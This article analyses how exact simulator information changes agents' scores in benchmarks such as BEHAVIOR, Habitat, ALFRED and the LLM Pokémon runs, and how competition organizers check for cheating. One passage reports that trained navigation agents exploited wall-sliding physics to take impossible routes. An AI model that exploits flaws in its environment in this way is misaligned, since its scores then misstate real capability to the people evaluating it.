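An instance of a BEHAVIOR task is one starting arrangement of the robot and the objects. For the public leaderboard, each team runs its agent once on each of ten public instances per task, then submits up to 1,000 result files and a video of each run. The team controls both the evaluator and the agent, so separating the two offers little protection. A dishonest team could run a modified evaluator and submit a wrapper that follows the rules with the results. The organizers forbid teams from editing the files or combining the best results from repeated runs, but they cannot detect every violation from the files.

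The videos give some evidence of how the robot behaved, but they show the views from its head and wrist cameras, not everything the agent received. If a robot goes directly to a cup in a closed cupboard, it might have read the cup's position from the simulator or learned from 200 human demonstrations that the cup is usually there.

The organizers therefore evaluate the top submissions themselves on hidden instances. In 2026, these scores replace the public ones in the final ranking. The rules page lists 10 hidden instances per task in one place and implies 20 in another; He et al. report 20. A team that invented its public results, selected its luckiest runs or tuned its agent to the ten public arrangements should score lower on the hidden instances.

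A team that smuggled simulator information through its wrapper might not score lower on the hidden instances. The organizers require the final evaluation to be reproducible from the submitted files, which include the wrapper. If they run the wrapper without noticing the smuggling, it will look up a cup's position as accurately in a hidden instance as in a public one. The team of He and colleagues averaged 0.613 in its own tests and 0.615 on the hidden instances. This close match is good evidence that the team reported its public results fairly and did not overfit to the public instances, but it reveals little about which inputs an agent used.

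The hidden instances do not test the agent in new houses either. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) updates, only the poses of task-relevant objects and the robot's starting pose changed in 2025, while the background furniture stayed in place. Under the 2026 rules, instances likewise differ in the initial states of objects and the initial pose of the robot. An agent can therefore learn the layout of a house in training and use it in the final test. Habitat's organizers prevented this by keeping the test houses private.

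BEHAVIOR's rules are unclear about how much of this stored knowledge they permit. The 2025 clarification allowed any offline information in training, provided that the agent did not query the simulator for privileged information during evaluation. A layout stored in a network's parameters meets that condition. A complete point cloud of the house, saved as a file inside the Docker image, arguably meets it too, because the agent would read the file without querying the simulator. Yet the rules forbid a full-scene point cloud during evaluation. An explicit rule on stored maps would remove the ambiguity.

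In December 2025, after the contest, the organizers published that year's hidden instances through their BEHAVIOR-1K account on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. Other researchers can now rerun the final test, but the instances are no longer secret, so the organizers needed new arrangements for 2026, when all 50 of the previous year's tasks returned.

### MineRL BASALT: no simulator data in training

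The rules of the 2022 MineRL BASALT competition, on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* page, applied the same restriction to training and evaluation. Agents had to complete four tasks in the building game Minecraft, and human judges compared recordings of their play. Entrants could use only what the supplied programming interface returned and could not extract other information from the game, even to train a network that would later play without it. They could, however, write rules by hand and use computer vision to detect objects in the picture.

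To enforce this, the organizers required teams to submit their training code as well as the finished agent. They examined the code of potential winners, then retrained each agent from scratch on specified hardware for at most four days. If the new agent was significantly worse and the team had no legitimate explanation, they disqualified the team. Among these five benchmarks, this is the only check that could uncover a forbidden source of training data, because watching an agent play doesn't reveal whether its network was trained on simulator labels.

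The case for this stricter rule depends on what the score is meant to measure. BASALT allowed agents to learn from recorded human play and from up to ten hours of human feedback, so its results could be evidence about the training method as well as the finished agent. They could show that the method can teach an agent a task using only the information a person would have. This matters for tasks outside simulators, where no program can label every object. A method that needs an exact object list during training would fail there, even if the finished agent never reads one. The rule also spares teams from modifying the game engine to keep up with rivals who do.

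The main objection is that the rule forbids useful methods that would leave the final agent's inputs unchanged, such as a privileged teacher, a privileged critic or an enemy flag like Lample and Chaplot's. Many robotics developers have a good simulator and want a working robot. For them, a contest that excludes these methods measures the wrong thing, so BEHAVIOR's more permissive rule suits its purpose better.

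BASALT's ban also had gaps. Entrants could upload up to 30 megabytes of their own data, so a team could have labelled screenshots with the simulator at home and presented them as hand-labelled. Retraining on those labels would reproduce the agent, so the check would not have revealed the violation. In the introductory track, the ban on simulator data in training still applied, but entrants submitted only the finished agent and its testing code, so the organizers had no training code to inspect.

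Retraining also takes much more computing than it used to. In the previous year's BASALT contest, the specified machine had one graphics processor, so four days of training came to 96 processor-hours. He and colleagues used about 7,095 processor-hours, on much faster hardware, to train just the base model of their 2026 BEHAVIOR entry, which would take almost ten months on a single processor of the same kind.

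## Experiments that add or remove one source of information

Researchers can measure how much a piece of privileged information helps an agent by comparing the agent's score when it uses its own estimate of that information with its score when it uses the simulator's exact record. This is an ablation, an experiment that replaces one component and keeps the rest fixed. Competitions rarely include one, because their rules give all entrants in a track the same inputs. Developers run most ablations to learn which part of their own agent to improve.

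The method works best on a modular agent, such as the Doom bot YanShi, because researchers can send the simulator's record straight to the planner without changing the planner's code.

### Perfect labels in a search for objects

*Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration* (Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that searches unfamiliar buildings for an object of a given category, such as a chair or a toilet. The agent has 500 steps to find such an object and stop within one metre of it. A detector trained on ordinary photographs outlines the objects in each camera image. The agent combines these outlines with a depth image to draw a top-down map with 15 object categories. Every 25 steps, a neural network chooses where on the map to search next, and a conventional path planner takes the agent there.

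For the ablation, Chaplot and colleagues replaced the detector's output with Habitat's own object labels, the equivalent of Doom's labels buffer. Over 1,000 episodes, the success rate rose from 54.4 to 73.1 percent and SPL from 0.199 to 0.457. Depth and position were exact in both conditions, so the difference comes from the labels alone. They report no uncertainty estimate. If the episodes were independent, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference in success rate would be about 4 points, far less than the 18.7-point gain. But the episodes took place in only five buildings, 200 in each, and the gap might be noticeably different in five other buildings.

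SPL rose more steeply than success because the routes also got shorter. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency of the successful episodes, which rose from 0.37 to 0.63. A false detection can send the agent across the building to the wrong object, and a missed detection can make it walk past the right one, so even a successful run can waste many steps.

Chaplot and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 27 percent of episodes to objects that the agent never found. True labels can't help there because they cover only what is in the camera's view. When they replaced the search network with one that explores without regard to the goal, success fell by 9.4 points, to 45.0 percent. Perfect labels therefore improved this agent's success rate about twice as much as goal-directed search did.

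### Depth and labels together

In *FILM*, Min, Chaplot and colleagues (2021) replaced two inputs, separately and together. Their agent follows ALFRED instructions such as "Put a heated apple on the counter". A language module sorts each instruction into one of seven types and fills in a list of subtasks. Because ALFRED forbids simulator depth and object masks in its test scenes, FILM estimates both from the colour image and merges them into a top-down map. An episode succeeds only if the agent completes every subtask.

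The ablation used 821 validation episodes in four rooms the agent had not seen in training and 820 in familiar rooms.

| Simulator information supplied | Success, unfamiliar rooms | Success, familiar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.10% | 24.63% |
| Object labels | 29.35% | 34.02% |
| Depth | 30.73% | 26.59% |
| Depth and labels | 55.05% | 43.22% |
| Depth, labels and the correct reading of the instruction | 62.48% | 47.44% |

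In the unfamiliar rooms, true labels alone added about 9 points and true depth alone about 11, but the two together added 35, probably because the map needs both. If the agent misjudges a mug's distance, it marks the mug in the wrong place, and if it mistakes the mug for a bowl, it marks the wrong object. Either mistake can end the episode, so when only one is corrected, the other often still causes a failure.

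The value of the labels therefore depends on the agent's depth input. They added 9 points when the agent was estimating depth and 24 when it already had true depth. This complicates one of the paper's conclusions. Min and colleagues describe depth as a bottleneck only in unfamiliar rooms, since true depth alone added just 2 points in familiar ones. But true depth added 9 points in familiar rooms once the agent had true labels. Experimenters can miss a bottleneck if they test inputs only one at a time.

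Even with all three kinds of help, the agent failed 37.5 percent of the episodes in unfamiliar rooms. Min and colleagues did not design it to search inside closed cupboards and drawers, and labels for visible objects do not reveal hidden ones, such as a knife in a drawer. The inability to search these places accounted for 16 percent of the original agent's failures in unfamiliar rooms.

They give no uncertainty for these figures. When they retrained the search component four more times, the success rate on the separate test set ranged from 23.5 to 25.5 percent. Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* that a different ALFRED agent varied by 3 points between random seeds. Their best version also beat both of its rivals in the unfamiliar validation rooms, scoring 13.8 percent, but in the unfamiliar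 test rooms it scored 8.57 percent, far behind one rival's 15.43 percent. Random variation cannot plausibly explain a gain of 35 points, but its exact size may be specific to four rooms. *Modular Framework for Visuomotor Language Grounding* (2021) reports similar replacements for another ALFRED agent, but only in familiar rooms, where FILM's results suggest that the effect of depth can look small.

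### A map for a Doom player

In *Playing Doom with SLAM-Augmented Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatti, Nardelli and colleagues (2016) trained a new agent for each set of inputs instead of changing the input of a finished agent. The agents played a deathmatch, with one point for each kill and a small adjustment for health gained or lost. Most of them received an overhead map as well as the picture. In one version of the map, a detector found the monsters and items, and a tracking program estimated the player's position. In the other, the game supplied exact information about all of these.

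| Inputs | Mean reward over 100 games |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 3.45 |
| Picture and estimated map | 6.91 |
| Picture and exact map, without objects | 6.62 |
| Picture and exact map, with objects | 9.50 |
| Exact map with objects, no picture | 3.16 |
| Human player | 45.00 |

Bhatti and colleagues give no error bars, and each figure is the best mean score for its setup, so small differences may be due to chance. Random play scored 0, so the exact map alone added about 3 points, nearly as much as the picture alone. An agent with both scored 9.50, so these inputs too were worth much more together than the sum of their separate scores.

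The rise from 3.45 to 9.50 reflects added memory as well as better perception, because the map keeps a record of walls that have left the screen, while the picture-only agent received just a few recent frames. The 2.59-point gap between the estimated and exact maps is the closest measure of the effect of perception errors. A more advanced learning algorithm gained almost as much, 2.24 points, from the picture alone.

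Even the agent with the estimated map used ViZDoom's depth buffer to track its position and draw the walls. The Visual Doom contest filled that buffer with noise in the same year, so the agent that scored 6.91 could not have entered.

### How to read a gap

A large gap between the scores with estimated and exact information shows that perception was holding the agent back. When the gap is small, better perception alone would not have helped much, and the agent's remaining failures come from planning or control. To compare experiments with different scales, one can divide the gap by the room for improvement:

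$$\frac{S_{\text{exact}} - S_{\text{est}}}{S_{\text{max}} - S_{\text{est}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{est}}$ is the score with estimated information, $S_{\text{exact}}$ is the score with the simulator's information, and $S_{\text{max}}$ is the highest score one could hope for. In the table below, $S_{\text{max}}$ is 100 percent for the household tasks and 45, the human player's score, for Doom.

| Experiment | Estimated | Exact | Share of the shortfall removed |
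|---|---|---|---|
| Object search, labels | 54.4% | 73.1% | 41% |
| FILM, depth and labels, unfamiliar rooms | 20.1% | 55.1% | 44% |
| FILM, depth and labels, familiar rooms | 24.6% | 43.2% | 25% |
| Doom, overhead map | 6.91 | 9.50 | 7% |

Perception was a serious bottleneck in the object search and in FILM's unfamiliar rooms, but removing that bottleneck still left more than half of the failures. Perception was only a minor bottleneck in Doom. The agent there earned only about a fifth of the human's reward even with a perfect map, so it mostly lacked skill in using what it knew.

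These percentages also depend on whether the researchers retrained the agent after changing its input. In the two-door example, the labels are worth 0.2, but an agent trained with them loses 0.5 if it has to act without them and isn't retrained. An agent that has learned to look first may keep looking when it is given the labels without retraining, and still score 0.8, so the labels appear to be worth nothing. Measuring their actual value requires training a separate agent for each condition and comparing the two.

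Adding exact information to a finished agent tends to understate the information's value, because the agent keeps behaviours that it needed only when the information was poor. FILM may be an example. Its camera mostly points 45 degrees downwards because its depth estimates are more reliable at that angle, but this narrows its view and makes small objects harder to find. With true depth, it could have looked up. If its policy was unchanged and it kept looking down, the measured gain from true depth is too small.

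Removing information from a trained agent tends to overstate the information's value, because the agent may depend on an input that it could have learned to do without. Bhatti and colleagues found that agents trained on maps with heavy random errors scored between 2.94 and 3.92, close to the picture-only agent's 3.45. They conclude that the network learned to ignore the map. An agent trained on exact maps and then given noisy ones would have had no chance to learn to ignore them.

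A gap measured with exact information can also overstate how much better vision would help. A simulator labels every visible pixel correctly, even those of objects too small or distant for any detector to recognize. Chaplot and colleagues write that better segmentation could improve performance by around 19 points, but that is an upper limit for this agent, which a real detector would probably not reach.

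Retraining also has a drawback, since two trained agents can differ by chance as well as because of the information they received. The most informative design would report both kinds of result, with several training runs for each, but none of these three papers does so.

### Language models that receive the board as text

The detectors and planners in these experiments are five to ten years old, so the gaps measured with them are a poor guide to current agents. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR contest, robots had to recognize objects themselves, and the second-place entry still averaged 0.615 on the hidden instances. That score is not comparable with FILM's success rates because BEHAVIOR gives partial credit, but BEHAVIOR's chores are longer and more varied.

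Since 2025, many developers have tested general-purpose language models on games without training them on those games. They connect the model to the game through a harness, a program that prepares the model's inputs and turns its replies into button presses. A harness can send the model a screenshot. It can also read the game's state from the computer's memory and supply it as text, so the model does not have to interpret the picture.

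*lmgame-Bench* (2025) measured how much this help changes scores. Its six games include Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can ruin a level with one wrong push, and 2048, in which the player slides numbered tiles together. In both, the harness can replace the image with a list of objects and coordinates from the game's own data, such as "Box at (2,3)". The table gives the average score and the spread over three runs, with and without this replacement and with everything else unchanged.

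| Model | Sokoban, image | Sokoban, text | 2048, image | 2048, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 ± 0.6 | 5.3 ± 2.1 | 97.6 ± 29.2 | 117.0 ± 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 6.0 ± 2.0 | 120.5 ± 3.9 | 117.4 ± 5.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 114.2 ± 7.2 | 115.3 ± 2.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 44.6 ± 11.8 | 73.7 ± 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 57.8 ± 16.4 | 66.3 ± 9.6 |
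| GPT-4o | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 70.4 ± 15.2 | 73.3 ± 5.4 |

Perception was the bottleneck for o4-mini and Gemini in Sokoban. They could plan several pushes ahead but could not reliably read the board from the image. In 2048, Gemini's score barely changed, so it could presumably read the tiles already.

The zeros are harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored zero in Sokoban whether it was given the image or the text, so its planning was inadequate even when it had the exact board. The result doesn't show whether its vision was good, because an agent that plans too badly to score will show no gap between the two conditions, however poor its vision. Measuring a gap would require an easier puzzle.

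In the game 2048, the three weakest models gained more from a memory of recent moves with written lessons than from the exact board. The memory raised GPT-4o's score from 70.4 to 107.0, while the exact board raised it only to 73.3. Another model, o3, wrote the lessons, so part of the gain may come from o3's skill rather than from memory. Random play scored 100.4, so GPT-4o did worse than chance without either aid.

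A Sokoban board is fully visible on the screen, so the text contained nothing that a person could not have seen. But it changed the format, and a language model is trained on far more text than game screens, so the gap may come partly from the model handling text better, as well as from its visual errors. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) describes a harness with text, image and combined modes, which would let researchers check whether the text still helps when the model also has the picture.

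Describing a game in text can also show how much difficulty remains when an agent doesn't need perception. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested language models on two-player games with no chance or hidden information, and found the models unreliable even in simple games. Better vision would not have helped them, because the harness described the position in words.

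### What the Pokémon models received

Pokémon is a much longer test, in which the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures and wins battles. The game's memory also contains facts that are not on the screen. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of several video games, reads Pokémon Red's map, the player's coordinates, both sides' creatures and the inventory from memory and sends them to the model as text. Its scores on the game therefore reflect the model's decisions and give little evidence of whether it can play from the picture.

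*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Google's model playing Pokémon Blue in a harness that combined a screenshot with selected information from the game's memory, "intended to give sufficient information to play the game". A second copy of the model reviewed the play every 25 turns and pointed out mistakes, and another tool worked on boulder puzzles. The report compares Gemini models in the same harness and finds that the choice of model had a strong effect. Because the models all received the same information, this comparison can't show how much the memory readings contributed.

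Claude's harness gave less help, but it still provided more than the picture. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a description of an early setup, lists a tool that finds paths to given coordinates. In the later runs described in *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the harness marked items and characters with text labels and highlighted the squares that the player could walk on. A commenter on the post points out that Claude did not need the special move that people normally use to light up one dark cave in Pokémon Red, because the harness highlighted the walkable squares there too.

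Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. Its two predecessors got stuck near the end, in a cave where the player must push boulders onto floor switches. According to the post, they got stuck because they could not see the switches. Another commenter disagrees and recalls that Opus 4.6 noticed the odd-looking square but dismissed it as decoration, which would be a failure of reasoning rather than vision.

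An ablation could settle this disagreement. The harness could report only that a certain square looks different from its neighbours, which is information Opus 4.6 could get from better eyesight. Or it could identify the square as a switch, which would also do the reasoning the commenter has in mind. If the model solved the puzzle only with the second message, its problem was reasoning. Nobody appears to have run this test. The developer had removed some earlier aids, and gave Opus 4.7 tools to enlarge parts of the screen and store screenshots, and let it press more buttons per turn. The post's discussion mentions no run of the older models in the new harness, so it is unclear exactly how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from its inputs.

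*Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, describes a more limited change, which let the models attach permanent labels to places on the map to get around their weak vision and memory. It reports that the benefits were "immediate but marginal". The models wrote the labels themselves, so unlike labels taken from the game's memory, these could be wrong, and a door that a model misread would stay mislabeled.

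A harness can also help by narrowing the choices. Downing (September 2026) reported in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev, a program that is not a language model, finished the game in under a week by picking from a list of options. Such a list shows which actions are possible, which a person has to work out from the screen. Claude Opus 5 also coached Jev when it got stuck.

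Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, published in June 2026, reports that Fable 5 completed Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or other information from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the same game even with help from a harness. A model at this level can finish the game by reading only the screen, although extra information might still help it finish faster.

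Fable 5 had information about the game from its training as well as from the screenshots. A blogger repeated the experiment in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* and found that the model relied on facts that never appeared on the screen. In a follow-up, *The Brave Wanderer*, the blogger notes that the model had written down an item's name 141 turns before the game showed it. The blogger therefore ran the same model and harness on a fan-made Pokémon game whose translation came out in January 2026. For the same reason, the Doom organizers used maps that no entrant had seen.

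## Comparisons across rule changes and competition tracks

Competitions also provide evidence when organizers change the permitted inputs between years or run tracks with different inputs in the same year. They involve more teams than a single laboratory's ablation, but organizers seldom change only one thing at a time. Habitat's point navigation contest, in which a virtual robot must reach given coordinates in an unfamiliar building, is the most useful case because researchers later tested several of its changes separately.

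### Colour and depth in 2019

On AI Habitat's 2019 leaderboards, the best agent in the colour-only track scored an SPL of 0.805, and the best in the track with colour and depth scored 0.948. A team called Arnold won both tracks. Comparing winners can mislead if the tracks attract different teams, but four teams entered both.

| Team | SPL, colour only | SPL, colour and depth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
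| Arnold | 0.805 | 0.948 | 0.143 |
| CHROMA | 0.712 | 0.843 | 0.131 |
| ARF-RL | 0.699 | 0.788 | 0.089 |
| Mid-level-Features | 0.800 | 0.815 | 0.015 |

All four teams did better with depth, but by very different amounts. Mid-level-Features shared first place in the colour track and came sixth of ten in the depth track. Its gain from depth was small, perhaps because its vision system already judged distance well from colour. However, the leaderboards do not describe the agents, and a team could have entered a different design in each track.

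### What changed in 2020

In 2019, agents in both Habitat tracks had a perfect GPS and compass, which gave them the exact distance and direction to the goal at every step. The organizers removed this sensor in 2020 because a robot cannot rely on precise positioning indoors. Agents now received the goal's coordinates once, relative to the starting point, and had to track their own movements with a colour and depth camera. The organizers also added noise to the camera images and random errors to the agents' movements, based on measurements of a real robot called LoCoBot.

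The organizers' third major change was to turn off sliding. In 2019, an agent that walked into a wall at an angle slid along it, as characters do in many video games. Sliding makes a game smoother for human players, and several simulators had it on by default, including AI2-THOR, which ALFRED uses. The organizers turned it off because they found that trained agents exploited it to take routes that appeared to pass through walls and other impassable areas. These routes fail on a real robot because its bump sensors stop it when it touches an obstacle.

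Sliding is part of the physics and gives the agent no information, but it makes the position sensor more valuable because the agent cannot tell from its commands alone where it slid to.

The best SPL fell from 0.948 in 2019 to 0.21 in 2020, when the winner reached the goal in 28 percent of episodes. Several smaller changes also affect the comparison. The robot was wider, which made many old episodes impossible, so the organizers created new ones. It turned 30 degrees at a time instead of 10. One change made the task easier, since the robot could stop within 0.36 metres of the goal instead of 0.2.

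Headline scores are a poor guide to the value of a sensor. In the 2020 object-search contest, agents kept the perfect GPS and compass and had no added noise, yet the winner's SPL was only 0.10. Finding a chair in an unfamiliar house is harder than walking to known coordinates, even for an agent that knows exactly where it is.

### Separating localization from noise

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports an even steeper fall. Agents that succeeded in 99.6 percent of episodes under ideal conditions succeeded in 0.3 percent under the 2020 conditions. The drop reflects both the loss of the position sensor and the added noise. The agents were also designed for the old conditions, and removing an input from a finished agent tends to overstate the input's value.

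Datta, Maksymets and colleagues ran a more informative test in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020). They trained agents with and without exact localization, and with and without movement errors, and tested each on 994 episodes in 14 buildings. They added no noise to the camera.

| Movement | Exact localization | Success | SPL | SoftSPL | Average final distance from goal |
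|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | 94.8% | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.39 m |
| Exact | No | 9.9% | 0.096 | 0.726 | 1.57 m |
| Noisy | Yes | 92.4% | 0.650 | 0.671 | 0.27 m |
| Noisy | No | 2.8% | 0.022 | 0.515 | 2.32 m |

Removing localization alone cut the success rate by 85 points and SPL by 0.770. Adding movement errors alone cut the success rate by about 2 points and SPL by 0.216. When localization was already removed, adding movement errors lowered SPL by only another 0.074, because little of the score remained.

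Datta and colleagues introduced the SoftSPL measure because success and SPL give no credit to an agent that stops just short of the goal. It replaces success with the share of the distance covered:

$$\text{SoftSPL} = \left(1 - \frac{d_T}{d_0}\right)\cdot\frac{l}{\max(l,p)}$$

Here $d_0$ is the distance to the goal at the start, $d_T$ is the distance at the end, and $l$ and $p$ are the lengths of the shortest path and the agent's path, as in SPL. An agent that starts 10 metres from the goal and walks straight towards it but stops half a metre short scores 0 on SPL and 0.95 on SoftSPL.

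By this measure, the agents without localization did fairly well. They covered most of the distance but could not tell when they had arrived. An agent with perfect GPS does not have this problem, because it can stop when the remaining distance is almost zero.

Noise reduced SoftSPL more than the loss of localization did (0.194 versus 0.139). An agent with noisy movements still reaches the goal if it knows where it is, but it takes a longer route. Noise therefore explains much of the loss of efficiency, but most of the fall in success comes from losing localization.

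The choice of measure affected the 2020 ranking too. An entry based on Datta and colleagues' agent finished second by SPL (0.15), but had the best SoftSPL and stopped closest to the goal on average.

The leaderboard entry with the 0.3 percent success rate had a SoftSPL of 0.038 and finished 6.9 metres from the goal on average, so it barely approached the goal. Datta and colleagues' agents also lacked localization and had noisy movements, but they had trained under those conditions, and their SoftSPL was 0.515. Camera noise could account for some of this difference, but training probably accounts for much of it.

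Longer training without GPS and compass improves performance only to a limited extent. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which agents trained without them, but also without noise, had an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 0 after 100 million frames and 0.15 after 2.5 billion.

### Estimating position from the camera

Researchers recovered most of the lost performance with visual odometry, which estimates a camera's movement by comparing successive images. A neural network receives the frames from before and after an action and predicts how far the robot moved and turned. The agent uses the prediction to update its estimate of where the goal is:

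$$\hat v_{t+1} = \hat H_t\,\hat v_t$$

Here $\hat v_t$ is the estimated position of the goal relative to the robot, and $\hat H_t$ is the change of coordinates that corresponds to the predicted movement. Each update starts from the previous estimate, so errors can accumulate. If the robot misjudges its heading by 5 degrees, a goal 10 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres from its true position, which is more than twice the permitted stopping distance.

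The simplest alternative is dead reckoning, where the agent assumes that every command worked perfectly. Even with exact movements, Datta and colleagues' dead-reckoning agent had an SPL of 0.303, because it lost track of its position whenever it hit something. Their visual odometry raised the SPL to 0.508. But with noisy movements, their agent succeeded in 6 percent of episodes.

A classical robotics program, which built a map and located itself by matching visual features, reached the goal in about 70 percent of episodes with or without movement errors. It took long routes, partly because it made a random move one time in ten to avoid getting stuck, and its SPL with noise was 0.267. The task was therefore still possible without the sensor, and the learned agents depended on exact localization far more than the task required.

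Zhao and colleagues improved the odometry in several ways. They trained a separate network for each type of movement, since moving forward and turning change the image in very different ways. They also penalized predictions in which a turn and its reverse did not cancel out. On the validation buildings, their additions raised success from 61 to 81 percent without changing the part of the agent that chooses actions. On the public leaderboard, the agent reached 71.7 percent after some further training, ahead of the previous best of 64.5 percent and the 2020 winner's 29.0 percent on the same test.

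Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, isolated the effect of localization most cleanly. They trained one navigation network with exact localization, then froze it and tested it with different odometry networks. Success rose from 64.0 percent with the simplest odometry to 96.0 percent with the best. Most of the improvement came from using ten times as much training data, enlarging the odometry network and telling it which action the robot had just taken. With the simulator's exact localization, the same navigation network succeeded in 99.8 percent of episodes, despite noise in its movements and camera.

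The agent built by Partsey and colleagues scored 94 percent on the 2021 leaderboard. They report a gain of 23 percentage points over the best published result, but that result came from the 2020 leaderboard. An entry by Zhao and colleagues had scored 78 percent on the 2021 leaderboard, so the gain on the same test was 16 points.

These papers also show how the value of exact localization changed over time. The table compares agents' success on validation buildings with estimated and exact localization, with noise in both conditions.

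| Agent | Estimated localization | Exact localization | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | 6.0% | 92.4% | 86 points |
| Zhao and colleagues | 82% | 97% | 15 points |
| Partsey and colleagues | 96.0% | 99.8% | 4 points |

Datta and colleagues used the stricter stopping distance of 0.2 metres, which probably widened their gap. Even so, the exact sensor became much less valuable as agents got better at estimating the same information from permitted inputs. Organizers who rely on an old gap may therefore greatly overestimate how much a sensor would help current entrants.

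The gap between estimated and exact localization also depends on the buildings. When Partsey and colleagues tested their agent in a different collection of scanned buildings without retraining it, success fell to 79.4 percent with estimated localization and 94.4 percent with exact localization. The gap grew from 4 points to 15 because the odometry generalized to the new buildings less well than the navigation did. On a real LoCoBot, the agent covered 92 percent of the distance to the goal on average but stopped close enough in only one of nine attempts, so judging when it had arrived was still the main difficulty.

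All three teams trained their odometry networks on the simulator's exact record of the robot's movements. During evaluation, the networks had to predict those movements from images, much as Lample and Chaplot's Doom agent predicted whether an enemy was in view.

### How much of the fall came from localization?

An agent in the 2020 conditions could not have reached an SPL of 1, because random movement errors push it off the shortest path. To estimate the highest achievable SPL, Partsey and colleagues wrote a simple planner with access to the complete map of each building. It had an SPL of 0.845, compared with 0.798 for their trained agent with exact localization. The planner reached the goal slightly less often than the agent, in 98.6 percent of episodes, so its SPL is only a rough guide to the best possible score.

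The fall in SPL from 0.948 to 0.21 can be roughly divided between the loss of exact localization and the other changes. With exact localization but otherwise realistic conditions, Partsey and colleagues' agent had an SPL of about 0.80 and Zhao and colleagues' had 0.71. Noise, the ban on sliding and the new robot would then account for 0.15 to 0.24 of the fall, and the loss of exact localization for the remaining 0.50 to 0.59. Localization clearly accounts for the larger part, but the exact shares are uncertain because the estimate combines agents with very different amounts of training and scores from different test sets.

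None of the three papers reports a test that changes only sliding, so its effect on the score cannot be separated from that of the noise. The two effects interact because an agent that drifts into a wall now has to back away instead of sliding past.

### AlphaStar with and without a camera

DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar used a whole-map view in its ten private matches against two professionals and won them all. In January 2019, it played a live match with a camera view and lost to one of the two, Grzegorz Komincz.

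Some critics thought the whole-map view was unfair. DeepMind replied in its announcement of the matches that this version of AlphaStar had shifted its attention around the map about 30 times a minute, a rate similar to the professionals'. It had also trained two new agents against the same set of opponents, one with the whole-map view and one with the camera. The camera agent was almost as strong as the other, with a rating above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal scale. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions and not because of its view of the map.

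The camera agent that lost to Komincz had trained for seven days, whereas the agents that beat him earlier came from a group that had trained for 14. The live match therefore differed from the earlier ones in both the agent's view and its amount of training. Komincz had also faced AlphaStar in five matches by then and had time to study how it played.

The two new agents are the better comparison because DeepMind trained both in the same way. But it rated them internally, not in a series of matches against professionals, who might find weaknesses that other programs miss. For example, a person could attack in two places at once to exploit the camera agent's limited view. Later in 2019, DeepMind reported that a version with a camera-like view had reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. This shows that very strong play did not require the whole-map view, but not how much that view had helped.

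### BEHAVIOR's privileged track

In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the entries with privileged information did not have the highest scores. The best of the three, from a team called Embodied Intelligence, ranked fifth of 18 on the leaderboard. It scored 0.095 on the hidden instances, compared with 0.260 for the winner of the standard track. The other two ranked sixth and eighth, and the organizers did not test them on the hidden instances.

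Since an agent can always ignore extra inputs, this result mainly reflects which teams entered each track and what methods they used.

No team appears in both tracks, so teams cannot be compared with themselves here, which was possible for Habitat in 2019. The privileged track also had little competition, since Stanford offered three prizes in each track and the privileged track had only three entries. The leaderboard does not link to code or a report for any of the three, so outsiders cannot tell which privileged information they used or how.

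The two leading teams in the standard track both built on π0.5, a model already trained to control robots from camera images and written instructions. To use a list of object positions, a team had to modify such a model or start with another method, and a weaker model could easily hurt its performance more than the better information helped.

The tracks also differed less than their names suggest, because agents in the standard track already had depth and ground-truth segmentation (BEHAVIOR Challenge overview, 2025).

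The failures reported by the winning team, the Robot Learning Collective, suggest that the privileged track's object states and exact positions could have helped with some problems but not others. According to the team, many moments in a chore look alike, so an agent without a memory cannot tell which steps it has finished. The team added a component to track the current stage, which a privileged agent could often have worked out from the object states. The robot also tended to miss an object, close its gripper on nothing and continue, because the human demonstrations included no failed attempts. The team fixed much of this with a rule that reopened a fully closed gripper. Exact object positions might have prevented some misses, but they would not have taught the robot to try again after a miss.

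The Robot Learning Collective lacked the resources for thorough ablations. The runner-up ran some, but only on the task of turning on a radio. *Openpi Comet* (Qu, Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent succeeded 30 percent of the time with low-resolution colour images. Adding a depth image lowered the success rate to 20 percent, while adding a point cloud left it at 30 percent. Using higher-resolution colour images raised it to 60 percent. Without data on the robot's own joints, the agent never succeeded.

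The success rates in these tests are all multiples of 5 percent, which suggests about 20 attempts per setting. If so, the agent succeeded only two fewer times with depth than without it, which could easily be chance. The results still give no sign that depth helped this agent, and they show how an entrant might reasonably choose not to use a permitted input.

### Higher scores under stricter rules

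BEHAVIOR's scores rose sharply in 2026, although agents no longer received ground-truth segmentation. The best score on the hidden instances was 0.260 in 2025, while the second-placed agent in 2026, built by He and colleagues, scored 0.615.

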